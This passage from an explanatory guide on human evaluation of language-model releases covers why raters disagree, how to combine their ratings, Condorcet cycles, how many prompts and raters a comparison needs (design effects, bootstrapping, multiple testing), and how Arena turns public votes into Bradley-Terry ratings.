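Differences between regions need the same caution. Davani and colleagues list comments on which the regional majorities split. In four regions, most raters found a comment about transgender athletes offensive, while in the other four, most did not. With only three raters per region, such splits can easily arise by chance. If exactly half of the people in every region found a comment offensive, the eight majorities would split four to four 27% of the time.

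*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) reports a statistical model of the DICES ratings and some related ones. The model explained 58.8% of the variation when it included only a general tendency for each rater and each conversation, and 60.4% when it also included details such as race, gender, age and education. The increase was bound to be small because a rater's personal tendency already includes whatever that rater shares with a group. The result therefore shows that group membership explains little more once each rater's tendency is known, but not that groups rate alike.

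In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) found that giving their model raters' demographic details did not significantly improve its predictions of how individual raters would label toxic comments. The title refers to the mistake of assuming that a person will behave like the average member of their group.

Recruiting varied raters is still worthwhile because the result then depends less on one kind of person. But one retired tenant cannot represent all retired tenants, so to report a result for retired people, the tester needs enough of them to measure how much they differ from one another.

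### Why raters disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the reasons behind disagreements about chatbot responses. They used two large collections of comparisons, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which three to five people had judged each pair. By the researchers' definition, preferences diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these pairs and assigned one or more causes to each. These were some of the most common:

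| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt with several reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in poetry | 14% | 22% |
| Factual or other errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than raters' mistakes. Their evidence does not fully support this, because they inferred the causes from the responses without asking the raters. If one response is much longer than the other, for example, a disagreement could be attributed to length even when a rater clicked the wrong button. The last row also includes cases where some raters may have overlooked an error, which is a mistake rather than a preference.

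For a tester, the cause matters because each one needs a different remedy.

| Cause | Example | Typical sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Ben misses a wrong amount | He changes his answer when he looks again | Correct the answer or add raters |
| Vague criterion | "Better" means firmer to Ana and kinder to Ben | Their reasons refer to different qualities | Reword the question |
| Unclear item | The prompt doesn't say whether the tenant has moved out | Raters make different assumptions | Supply the missing facts |
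| Different expertise | Only a lawyer sees that the deadline has passed | Experts agree with one another but not with others | Let experts answer that question |
| Different values | Ana wants firmness and Ben wants warmth | Both keep their answers after hearing the other's reasons | Report the split |

A good first step is to ask raters the same questions twice, because random errors alone can make two raters with identical preferences disagree. If raters repeat their own answers 70% of the time and agree with one another 68% of the time, differences in taste explain very little of their disagreement. If those figures are 95% and 60%, the raters have stable differences. Xu and Jurgens cite research on four language tasks in which raters were inconsistent about 25% of the time, so some apparent disagreement between raters is usually due to individual raters' inconsistency.

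Even when raters disagree consistently, the cause may be a misunderstanding, so the next step is to ask for their reasons. *VariErr NLI* (2024) had four people judge how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other, and explain each answer. In a second round, all four judged everyone's explanations, including their own. The study counted an answer as an error if none of the people who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

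A tester could do the same with 50 of the letters that divided the raters most. If Ben reads "I chose B because it gives the right amount" and now sees that the amount is wrong, he made a mistake. If he still accepts "I chose B because it is friendlier", he has a preference. The method doesn't identify raters who confidently believe something false, so the tester needs to check facts separately.

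Unclear items are easier to find if raters can say they don't understand them. Davani and colleagues offered this option but left those answers out of most of their analysis. Raters in North America, Oceania and Western Europe chose it for about 6% of the comments, compared with 2% to 4% in the other regions. This is surprising because the comments were in English. People in some places may be more willing to admit confusion, in which case discarding these answers removes more responses from some groups than from others.

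Raters can disagree about one item for several reasons. If the prompt doesn't say whether the tenant has moved out, Ana may assume the worst because she values firmness. Supplying the missing fact may reduce the disagreement without ending it.

### A standard too vague to apply

Even a detailed rubric can be too vague. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, Mao (2026) tested whether AI systems could generate questions that astronomers would later investigate. Raters read each question with summaries of later papers and labeled it as answered, partially addressed, raised by others but still open, or not addressed. They also judged what had happened to the assumption behind the question.

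Two human raters and five automatic judges labelled 90 questions. One human rater was a non-expert who had submitted one of the competing systems, and the other was a professional annotation team. Neither knew which system had generated each question. Both had definitions, worked examples and a procedure, yet they gave the same label only 41% to 44% of the time. Kappa was 0.17 for both judgements.

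Mao attributes the disagreement to the labels. "Answered" meant that later evidence "substantially" answered the question, but the instructions did not specify how much evidence that required. The non-expert labeled only nine questions "not addressed", far fewer than the professionals did.

One of Mao's other experiments supports this explanation. When an automatic judge labelled the questions again under identical instructions, it nearly always repeated its answers, with a kappa above 0.9. Mao then replaced the label names with codes such as "L1" but kept the definitions word for word, and kappa fell to 0.57. If the definitions had been precise enough, changing the names should have made little difference.

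The human evidence is less conclusive because one team was expert and the other was not, so a difference in expertise could also explain the low agreement. A second expert team would have helped separate the two explanations.

The study also shows that high agreement between raters can prove little. Two of the newest models agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.60, but each agreed with the professionals at only 0.21, so any standard the models shared was not the one the professionals used.

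Mao proposes using fewer labels, setting conditions that a reader can check, and testing whether people agree before anyone uses the labels. For the tenants' letters, "substantially complete" could become "states the amount, the address and a date for payment". This works for completeness, but no list of conditions will make everyone want the same tone.

### Combining the answers

The tester usually has to combine several raters' answers into one result, and **majority vote** is the simplest way. It cancels out many random mistakes but treats a narrow win the same as a unanimous one. Suppose the candidate wins 60 items by three votes to two and loses the other 40 by five to zero. It has won 60% of the items but only 180 of the 500 votes, or 36%. The pass criterion should therefore state whether the tester will count items or votes.

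**Weighting by reliability** gives more influence to raters who seem to be right more often. The usual method comes from a 1979 paper by Dawid and Skene, and it works even when nobody knows the right answers:

1. Take the majority answer on each item as a first guess.
2. Estimate how often each rater gives each possible answer when the guess is one thing or the other.
3. Use these error rates to calculate a new probability for each answer on every item.
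4. Repeat the second and third steps until the results stop changing.

Suppose the method estimates that Ana is right 90% of the time and that three other raters are each right 60% of the time. Ana says a letter contains the wrong amount, and the other three say it doesn't. If both answers were equally likely at the start, Ana's rating gives odds of 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9 in favour of her answer, and the other three ratings together give odds of (0.6 ÷ 0.4)³ = 3.4 in favour of theirs. The probability that Ana is right is 9 ÷ (9 + 3.4), or about 73%, so she outvotes the other three.

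This makes sense for amounts, which have a right answer, but it can give badly wrong results for matters of taste. If most raters like short letters and Ben nearly always prefers long ones, the method may estimate that he is right 10% of the time. It will then count his vote for a long letter as evidence that the short one is better.

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) used simulated raters to show that combining ratings can misrepresent a minority's opinions. The simulation had 150 raters, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority group, and 500 items with five ratings each. The two groups held opposite opinions on some items. Majority vote and the Dawid and Skene method both recovered the majority's opinions well, but they got the minority's wrong more often as the number of such items increased.

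Their own method estimates a separate right answer for each group, as well as how careful each rater is. It recovered the minority's opinions much better than the older methods did, and the majority's about as well. It was still less accurate for the minority, which had fewer ratings, than for the majority. Its estimates of raters' carefulness had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for a similar method that assumes one right answer for everyone.

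The simulation favoured this method because it gave all the careful raters in a group the same opinion, as the method assumes. The low agreement within groups in DICES and D3CODE suggests that real groups are far less uniform. If half of the older tenants like firm letters and half don't, the method will treat many sincere answers as careless.

Discussion works best when one rater has seen something the others missed. If Ana points out the wrong amount, the others can check it and correct their answers. On matters of taste, raters may defer to whoever is most confident or senior. The tester should record everyone's answers before the discussion, so that a three-to-two split stays on record even if the raters end up unanimous.

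**Reporting the whole distribution** of ratings preserves differences that an average hides. Suppose ten raters compare two letters on a scale from −2 ("old version much better") to +2 ("candidate much better"). The average is zero if all ten choose "about the same", but also if five choose −2 and five choose +2. In the second case, releasing the candidate would please half the raters and annoy the other half.

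A tester who has reason to expect differences between groups, such as tenants who speak English as a first language and those who don't, can report each group's results separately. The tester should choose the groups in advance and state how many people are in each. A 40% win rate among ten people could still reflect a true rate above 50%, so the tester should recruit more people from that group before drawing a conclusion.

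### How much disagreement to keep

Perspectivism is the view that researchers should preserve raters' differing opinions instead of reducing them to a single label. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes how this view developed. Researchers used to assume that every item had one correct label and that disagreement was noise. In one influential study, researchers asked people whether one sentence followed from another. Disagreement persisted as they collected more ratings, and random mistakes could not fully explain it.

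The argument for perspectivism is strongest when a question has no single right answer. Using the majority label then means recording what the largest group thinks and treating everyone else as mistaken. If 30% of users find a joke cruel, for example, they have not misread it. Xu and Jurgens add that merging everyone's answers is a value judgement, since it determines whose views count.

Kraus and Kroll object to the most extreme view, that every answer is equally valid, because some disagreement is always noise. Ivey and colleagues make a similar point about methods that learn from every rating, including ratings from people who clicked at random.

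It is hard to tell which disagreements are mistakes. Even after removing 19 raters, Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they need better ways to separate sincere beliefs from errors. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* reports that one warning sign in its data was disagreeing with other raters unusually often. The researchers inspected those raters' answers before excluding anyone, but the rule could still remove sincere people with unusual views and make the group look more united than it was.

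Preserving disagreement also has drawbacks. The tester needs more ratings for each item and may have to collect sensitive personal details. Xu and Jurgens warn that dividing people into demographic groups can hide the differences within each group, which would make its members seem to agree when they don't.

Kraus and Kroll interpret disagreement according to the type of question. The first type concerns content that anyone can observe, such as whether a letter contains a date, and disagreement about it is an error. The second concerns patterns that careful instructions can mostly define, such as whether the letter makes a threat. Disagreement here may point to unclear instructions or a truly ambiguous letter. The third concerns judgements that depend on personal experience and beliefs, such as whether a tenant would feel comfortable sending the letter, and disagreement about these is part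 of the result.

This is a sensible rule for testing a new version, as long as the tester applies it to each question rather than to the whole test. A rater can sincerely prefer the friendlier letter even if they didn't notice that the amount requested is wrong.

### Majorities that go in circles

Even if every rater is careful and consistent, a majority may have no consistent order of preference. Suppose a company has three versions of its assistant, and its users form three equal groups:

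| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Version 3 | Version 2 | Version 1 |
| B | Version 2 | Version 1 | Version 3 |
| C | Version 1 | Version 3 | Version 2 |

Groups A and B prefer version 2 to version 1. Groups A and C prefer version 3 to version 2. Groups B and C prefer version 1 to version 3. Each version therefore beats one of the others by two groups to one and loses to the other by the same margin.

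This is called the Condorcet paradox, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician. Each rater has a clear ranking, and the circle appears only when the tester adds up the votes. A single rater's circular preferences, by contrast, may be a sign of carelessness or shifting criteria.

A company that compared each candidate only with the version in use could replace version 1 with version 2, and then version 2 with version 3. If it tested version 1 again, version 1 would beat version 3. The company would then be back where it started, even though every release had passed its test by a large margin.

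No quality score can represent these results, because version 2 would need a higher score than version 1, version 3 a higher score than version 2, and version 1 a higher score than version 3. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) makes this point about the reward models that developers use in training, which give each response a single score.

Circles can also arise when a company combines several measurements. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated measures such as accuracy, speed and output length as voters choosing between language models on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions. It found at least one circle in 51 of the 57 subjects, though it searched every set of three from six measures, which made a circle fairly easy to find. The result does not show how often people's preferences are circular, but it is a reason to be wary of rules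 such as "release the version that wins on two of our three measures".

Three versions can't form a circle, with 2 preferred to 1, 3 to 2 and 1 to 3, if each preference must be held by more than two-thirds of users. Anyone with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences, so the three majorities add up to at most 200%. But a company that required more than two-thirds of users to prefer each new version would reject many real improvements, and longer circles could still occur.

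Including a fixed older version in each test is more practical, and it also reveals small losses that add up over several releases. If the results form a circle, more votes from the same population will not produce an overall winner. The company then has to decide another way, such as choosing the version that the fewest people strongly dislike or letting users pick the style they prefer.

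## How many prompts and raters a comparison needs

If the candidate version wins 54% of the comparisons, the lead could be real or due to luck in the choice of prompts and raters. A larger test makes luck a less likely explanation, but every rating costs money, so the tester has to work out the size in advance.

### A formula for independent ratings

The calculation starts from the smallest lead that would matter to the decision. The tester also chooses the power of the test, which is the chance of detecting a lead of that size if it exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. If every rating is independent of the others, the number needed is

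n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 ÷ d²

where d is the distance of the true win rate from 50%. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, the 0.84 gives 80% power, and 0.25 is the variance of a single vote when the versions are nearly level (0.5 × 0.5).

| True win rate | Ratings for 80% power | Ratings for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 196 | about 260 |
| 55% | 784 | about 1,050 |
| 52% | 4,900 | about 6,570 |
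| 51% | 19,600 | about 26,300 |

Halving the lead quadruples the number of ratings needed to detect it. Detecting a true win rate of 52% would cost $24,500 at the $5 per pair that Mikhailov and colleagues paid for detailed judgements.

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, applied this formula to votes from Arena, using 90% power and leaving out ties. Among 34 pairs of models with at least 200 votes each, the median pair was unequal enough to need only 26 votes. Six pairs had win rates within ten points of 50%, and these typically needed about 500 votes. Two versions of the same model are more likely to resemble those six.

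Lee suggests running a pilot of 30 to 100 comparisons and putting the observed lead into the formula. In one example, a win rate of 56% in a pilot of 50 gives a required test size of 731 ratings. But a pilot that small can't estimate the true lead precisely. The 95% confidence interval for that win rate, a range calculated so that 95% of such ranges contain the true value, runs from 42% to 70%. It is safer to plan for the smallest lead that would matter and use the pilot to measure how much the raters vary.

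Many published tests have been too small. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 117 comparisons from a 2019 conference on language processing. Of these, 69% used 100 items or fewer, and the most common number of ratings per item was three. The paper's simulations, with realistic variation among items and raters, suggested that a test with 100 items and three raters could reliably detect only differences of at least a fifth of the rating scale.

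A small test that finds a winner tends to exaggerate the lead. In one example, 65% of people prefer system B. A test with 100 people detects this preference more than 80% of the time, but a test with 25 detects it only about 30% of the time. A result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as lopsided less than 5% of the time. With 25 people, B needs at least 18 votes, or 72%, to reach that threshold, so every significant win for B overstates the true 65%.

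### Why ratings are not independent

The formula assumes that each new rating adds as much information as the last. This is rarely true, because testers usually collect several ratings of each item and many from each rater.

If the old version's letter asks for the wrong amount, five raters may all vote against it, but their votes are mostly evidence about that one letter. Similarly, if Ana likes tables and the candidate uses more of them, she may choose the candidate on most of her 100 items. Her votes are much stronger evidence of her own preferences than of other users' preferences.

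The design effect is the factor by which this repetition inflates the variance of the win rate:

design effect = 1 + (K − 1) × r_item + (M − 1) × r_rater

K is the number of ratings per item, and M is the number of ratings per rater. The correlation r_item measures how alike two people's ratings of the same item are, and r_rater measures how alike one person's ratings of different items are. Each correlation is zero if those ratings are no more alike than two ratings picked at random from the test. Dividing the total number of ratings by the design effect gives the number of independent ratings that would be equally informative.

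For votes between two responses, r_item is close to Krippendorff's alpha, so a second rating of the same item adds less information when raters agree more.

Automatically scored benchmarks have a similar problem. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), the origin of much current practice, gives the example of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Treating the questions as independent gave a standard error (the typical size of the error from sampling) of 0.44 points. Allowing for the shared passages raised it to 1.34 points, a design effect of about nine.

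Even a tiny correlation matters in a large group. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared models with neighbouring ranks on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with an average of 859 questions in each of 14 subjects. The median design effect was 1.88, which a correlation of only about 0.001 is enough to produce in groups of that size. For one pair of models it was 31.5, because the gap between them came mainly from particular subjects. A tester whose prompts include many messages about the same law should expect some correlation among those messages too.

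### A worked case

Suppose 20 raters judge 400 prompts, with five ratings for each prompt. That makes 2,000 ratings, or 100 per rater, and the candidate wins 54% of them. Let r_item be 0.3 and r_rater be 0.05. The 95% interval is

54% ± 1.96 × √(0.54 × 0.46 × design effect ÷ 2,000)

| What the tester allows for | Design effect | Equivalent independent ratings | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 2,000 | 51.8% to 56.2% |
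| Shared prompts | 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 | 909 | 50.8% to 57.2% |
| Shared prompts and raters | 2.2 + 99 × 0.05 = 7.15 | 280 | 48.2% to 59.8% |

The first two intervals suggest that the candidate is better. The third includes 50%, so the test has not shown which version users prefer.

Even a correlation of 0.05 represents large differences between people. If all 20 raters had the same tendencies, their personal win rates over 100 comparisons would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 5 points. With r_rater at 0.05, the standard deviation is about 12 points, so roughly two-thirds of raters would have a personal win rate between 42% and 66%. A tester can estimate r_rater from a pilot by comparing the observed spread with the spread expected from chance.

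Adding prompts does not solve the problem if the same 20 people judge them, because M grows along with the total. Here are some alternatives, all with an observed win rate of 54%:

| Prompts | Ratings per prompt | Raters | Total ratings | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 5 | 20 | 2,000 | 48.2% to 59.8% |
| 4,000 | 5 | 20 | 20,000 | 49.0% to 59.0% |
| 2,000 | 1 | 20 | 2,000 | 48.7% to 59.3% |
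| 400 | 5 | 200 | 2,000 | 50.4% to 57.6% |
| 2,000 | 1 | 200 | 2,000 | 51.4% to 56.6% |

Collecting ten times as many prompts and ratings barely narrows the interval, but spreading the same number of ratings over ten times as many raters narrows it considerably. With 20 raters, the interval would be 49.1% to 58.9% even if the number of prompts were unlimited. Their votes can never provide more information than 20 ÷ 0.05 = 400 independent ratings, and the simple formula requires 784 to detect a true win rate of 55%. Detecting it would therefore take at least 784 × 0.05, or about 40 raters, however many items each one judged. For a true win rate of 52%, the minimum is 245 raters.

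In practice, a comparison needs more than the minimum. If each rater judges 20 items and each prompt gets one rating, the design effect is 1.95. Detecting a 55% win rate then takes about 1,530 prompts and 77 raters. With five ratings per prompt, the comparison needs about 494 prompts, 124 raters and 2,470 ratings.

If a tester ignores differences between raters, a larger test can be more misleading. With 4,000 prompts and 20 raters, treating the ratings as independent gives a margin of 0.7 points when it should be 5.0. The resulting interval would contain the true win rate about one time in five, compared with about half the time for the 400-prompt test. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) describes the same pattern for automatic judges. When the calculation ignored differences due to the choice of judge and the wording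 of its instructions, the intervals contained the true value less often as the data grew.

**How large the correlations are in practice.** *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), a study of short stories, had about as much rater variation as the worked case, or more. Seven students compared stories by models trained to reason before responding with stories by models without that training. In one of the three comparisons, GPT-5 won 60% of 140 votes on 20 pairs of stories against the older GPT-4o. If the votes had been independent, the interval would have been 51.9% to 68.1%, a clear win for GPT-5. The researchers used a statistical model that allowed for differences among both pairs and raters, and got 43.4% to 77.5%, which includes 50%. This implies a design effect of roughly 4.4, so the 140 votes gave about as much information as 32 independent ones.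 Over all 60 pairs in the study, one student chose the reasoning model 80% of the time and another only 37%.

For other tasks, r_rater can be close to zero. In *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Statistical Programming* (2025), raters scored code against a fixed rubric. The variance between raters was 0.0014, and the remaining variance was 2.80. The estimate is rough because only three raters scored each attribute, but it makes sense that people differ less when checking code against a rubric than when choosing a story.

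If the company cares only about the opinions of these 20 raters, for example because they are the lawyers who will use the assistant, it can leave r_rater out of the calculation. To generalise to other people, it has to include r_rater. With few raters, the interval also needs to be somewhat wider than the formula gives. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026), a paper on planning benchmarks, cites earlier findings that standard errors based on a small number of groups tend to be too small.

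### More prompts or more ratings per prompt

For a fixed number of ratings and raters, the design effect is smallest with one rating per prompt, because K − 1 is then zero. Experiments with real ratings support this. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) collected nearly 140,000 ratings of translated passages from professional translators. They repeatedly drew smaller tests from these ratings and measured how often two tests of the same design agreed about which systems were better. Rating each passage once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many passages twice.

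Rankings were also more stable when the same rater judged every system's translation of a text, and when all raters did an equal share of the work. Pairwise comparisons automatically meet the first condition. The second requires limiting how many items a fast rater can take.

Some prompts are expensive to write, however. A maintainer may spend more than 40 hours writing one FrontierCode task, and in that case collecting several ratings of each task is a better use of money than writing more tasks. Testers also can't measure disagreement between raters if each prompt gets only one rating, so it is worth collecting several ratings for a random subset of prompts.

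Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology, reached a different conclusion in *Forest vs Tree*. They studied a different kind of test, which compares models' labels with people's, for example on whether a comment is toxic. They simulated a model A that drew its labels with the same probabilities as people, and a model B whose probabilities included some random noise. They varied the number of items and the number of labels per item, and checked how easily a test could tell that A was better.

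The best split depended on the measure. Accuracy is the share of items on which the model's most common label matches the most common human label. Total variation measures how far the model's whole distribution of labels is from the human one. These were the smallest budgets that gave a significant result when noise made up 30% of model B's probabilities:

| Data used for the simulation | Accuracy | Total variation |
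|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 labels, 1 per item | 1,000 labels, 120 per item |
| DICES | 1,000 labels, 1 per item | 500 labels, 80 per item |
| D3CODE | 2,500 labels, 2 per item | 1,000 labels, 140 per item |

A measure that depends on whether people split 60–40 or 90–10 needs many labels per item, because a single label can't show the split. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) conclude that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that reliable results often require more than ten. They also conclude that about 1,000 ratings can be enough if they are divided well between items and raters. A related study, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), also found that collecting up to 100 responses per item could make results more reproducible on a fixed budget.

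The recommendation of more than ten raters is less firm than it sounds. When Pandita and colleagues looked for the narrowest confidence interval instead of the most significant result, five to seven labels worked best for total variation on the same three datasets. They also did not test their advice on real data because they had no budget to collect new ratings.

The original simulation by Pandita, Welty and colleagues treated every label as if it came from a different person. Their 2026 paper, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, dropped this assumption by resampling real labels. In the Toxicity dataset, the same raters had labelled comments in batches of 20. A test of accuracy needed 500 labels when the simulation ignored who had given each one, but 2,500 when it kept the batches and their raters together. With a smaller difference between the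 models, the number of labels needed rose from 1,000 to 5,000.

The result for DICES was more extreme. With the smaller difference between models, a test of accuracy needed 25,000 labels if the simulation ignored which rater gave each label. If the simulation tracked this, no number of labels up to 50,000 was enough. The worked case has a similar limit, because more prompts can't make up for having too few raters.

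Raters didn't choose between two responses in either study. The simulated models were meant to match human labels, whereas a win rate measures how often people prefer one response to another. The figure of 1,000 ratings therefore doesn't apply to confirming a win rate of 52%, which takes 4,900 ratings even if they are all independent. But a tester should still choose the split to suit the question, and record which rater gave each answer, because calculating r_rater and resampling raters both require those records.

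Some testers need a dependable result for each item, for example to find the letters that divide users most. *PainterBench* (2026), a benchmark of drawings by language models, shows how to choose the number of ratings in that case. If r is the correlation between two raters' scores of the same drawing, the number of raters needed for an average score with a reliability of 0.75 is

k = 3 × (1 − r) ÷ r

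rounded up. Reliability here is the expected correlation between the average scores of two separate groups of that size. A correlation of 0.3 requires seven raters, and one of 0.2 requires twelve, which is the number the researchers chose after a pilot with 30 drawings.

### Getting more from each rating

When raters score each response separately, the tester should use a paired analysis, which subtracts the old version's score from the candidate's on each item and analyses the differences. Suppose each version's scores have a variance of 1 across items, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5. Treating the sets as unrelated gives the difference a variance of 1 + 1 = 2. Pairing reduces it to 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 1, so the test needs half as many items for the same precision.

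**Several responses per prompt.** Collecting more responses to each prompt from each version makes the result depend less on chance. Miller calculates that on a test with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten could reduce the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Wang estimates the combined benefit for HumanEval, a programming benchmark with 164 problems. A comparison of two typical models could detect a difference of about 11 points with neither method, 8 points with either one alone, and 2 to 4 points with both.

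Human ratings cost far more than automatic scoring, but a tester who has already paid for five ratings per prompt can still benefit by showing each rater a newly generated pair of responses. If this reduces r_item from 0.3 to 0.2, the design effect from shared prompts falls from 2.2 to 1.8 without any extra ratings. But when two raters disagree, the tester no longer knows whether the cause is their taste or the different responses they saw. The story study used only one response from each model per prompt, so some of its results may reflect an unusually good or bad story.

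Suppose 20% of the ratings are ties and the candidate wins 56% of the rest. Counting each tie as half a win lowers the win rate to 54.8%, but it also lowers the variance of a vote from 0.25 to about 0.20, and the two effects cancel out. The test needs about 680 ratings, including ties, for 80% power whether the tester drops the ties or counts them as half a win. The tester can therefore choose the rule that suits the decision, and can find the total number of ratings by dividing the required number of non-tied ratings by the expected share of non-ties.

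Leaving ties out gives more influence to raters who rarely use them. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, some people never called a tie, while others called one in up to 25.7% of comparisons. Counting ties as half a win keeps the number of ratings from each person equal.

### Resampling items and raters

The design effect is useful for planning, but it assumes equal workloads and requires estimates of both correlations. After the test, the tester can calculate an interval directly from the votes by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples from the data already collected to imitate repeating the test.

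*The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007) describes a method for data with two sources of variation:

1. Put the votes in a table with one row per item and one column per rater.
2. Draw as many rows as the table has, at random and with replacement, so that some items appear several times and others not at all.
3. Draw the columns in the same way.
4. Keep the votes where the drawn rows and columns meet, and calculate the win rate.
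5. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the win rates.

If the draw includes one prompt three times and Ana twice, her vote on that prompt counts six times. The win rate shifts noticeably when a draw includes many raters like Ana, so the interval reflects differences between raters as well as between prompts.

Many testers resample only the items. *ActReview* (2026), a study of models that write peer reviews, does this for its pairwise comparisons, counting each tie as half a win. The resulting interval for the win rate accounts for variation across items but not across raters. In the worked case, this interval would be close to the middle row of the first table and would suggest that the candidate had won.

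Resampling both items and raters only approximates the variance. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) cites an earlier proof that no resampling method gets the variance exactly right when the same raters judge many of the same items. Resampling also can't add variety that the data lack, so we can't learn much about the wider public by resampling five raters. The main alternative is a statistical model with separate terms for items and raters, like the one in the story study.

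Simulation can help plan designs too complicated for the formula. In Card and colleagues' procedure, the tester invents raters and items with realistic variation, generates votes with a known lead, and analyses them exactly as in the real test. Power is the share of simulated tests that detect the lead. *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026) used a simulation to plan a comparison of 24 systems and found that at least 80 participants were needed for a 90% chance of recovering the correct ranking.

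### Showing that the candidate is no worse

To show that the candidate is not worse than the old version by more than a stated margin, the tester checks whether the whole interval is above the limit, which is 45% for a margin of five points. The final interval in the worked case, 48.2% to 59.8%, passes this test, though it doesn't show that the candidate is better.

In the earlier example of the tenants' assistant, the candidate won 50% of 200 items about the law, and the company needed to rule out a win rate below 45%. With one independent rating per item, the interval is 43.1% to 56.9%, so 200 items are not enough. If the two versions are equally good, the company needs 784 independent ratings for the candidate to have an 80% chance of passing. If the candidate's true win rate is 48%, only three points above the limit, the company needs about 2,180.

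With only 20 comparisons, a win rate of 50% has an interval of 28% to 72%, so the new version could be much worse than the old one. Lee argues that researchers often mistake such results for evidence that the two versions are equally good, and should instead report that the test was too small.

The rule for ties matters more here than in a test of which version is better. Suppose half of the ratings are ties and the candidate wins 42% of the rest. Its win rate is 42% if ties are left out, which is below the 45% limit, but 46% if each tie counts as half a win, which is above it. The tester therefore has to choose the margin and the tie rule together.

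*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses two checks that would also suit a test with human raters. The first compares two samples from the same model, so there is no true difference between the sources. A tester could have raters compare pairs of responses from the old version, with one response in each pair randomly labelled "candidate" in the records. A win rate far from 50% would reveal a fault in the procedure. The second check uses pairs with a known difference, such as a good letter and a deliberately damaged copy, to confirm that raters can detect it.

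### Many tests, some false wins

Suppose the two versions are equally good, and the tester compares them separately on 20 kinds of prompt. If each test has a 5% chance of producing a false win for the candidate and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false win is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If a developer reports only that the candidate "is significantly better at poetry", that result may be due to chance.

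If the candidate has to win on all 20 kinds of prompt to be released, a single false win won't be enough. But if it only has to win on one, a useless change will usually pass.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted risk by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each must meet a 0.25% level instead of 5%, which keeps the chance of any false win below 5%. This roughly doubles the number of ratings each test needs for the same power, which is another reason to set criteria for only a few groups.

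The story study compared three pairs of models on six questions about the stories and reported 18 intervals, without correcting for the number of comparisons. Five intervals excluded 50%. Chance alone would produce about one such interval on average, so some of the differences are probably real. But two of the five had lower limits of only 50.1% and 51.2%, and correcting for 18 tests would widen both intervals enough to include 50%.

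Checking the results every day and stopping at the first significant win creates the same problem, because each check is another chance for a false alarm. So does testing many private variants of a model and publishing only the best score. The most convincing way to confirm an unexpected win in one group is to run a second test with new prompts and new raters. If the first win was luck, the second test has a 5% chance of repeating it.

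## Ranking versions by public vote

Few companies can pay for the tens of thousands of ratings needed to confirm a narrow lead, but a public website can collect them for free. The best-known such site is Arena, which opened in May 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. By 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) had collected 9,241,799 votes on 427 models for its Text board, the main ranking of chat models.

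### How votes become scores

A visitor to Arena types any prompt and receives responses from two anonymous models. The visitor votes for the better response and then sees the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names appear don't count.

The voters are self-selected and write their own prompts. Each pair of chat responses gets only one vote, from the person who wrote the prompt, so nobody can measure how much voters disagree about it.

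Arena calculates its scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians developed for paired comparisons. The model gives each competitor a strength, s, and assumes that A beats B with probability

P = s_A ÷ (s_A + s_B)

If A is twice as strong as B, the odds are two to one and A wins 67% of the time. Strengths multiply, which makes them awkward to read, so Arena converts them to a rating R = 400 × log₁₀(s) plus a constant. Substituting this into the first formula gives

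P = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) ÷ 400))

A lead of 400 points therefore means odds of ten to one. The constant cancels out, so only the gap between two ratings matters. These are some gaps, with examples from 22 November:

| Gap in points | Expected win rate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 51.0% | Gemini 4 Carbon (1,527) against Gemini 4 Argon (1,520) |
| 20 | 52.9% | Gemini 4 Carbon against Claude Opus 5.5 (1,507) |
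| 34 | 54.9% | Gemini 4 Carbon against Muse Spark 1.2 (1,493), in 15th place |
| 100 | 64.0% | |
| 400 | 90.9% | |

The top 15 entries are so close that the first would lose to the last in about nine comparisons out of 20.

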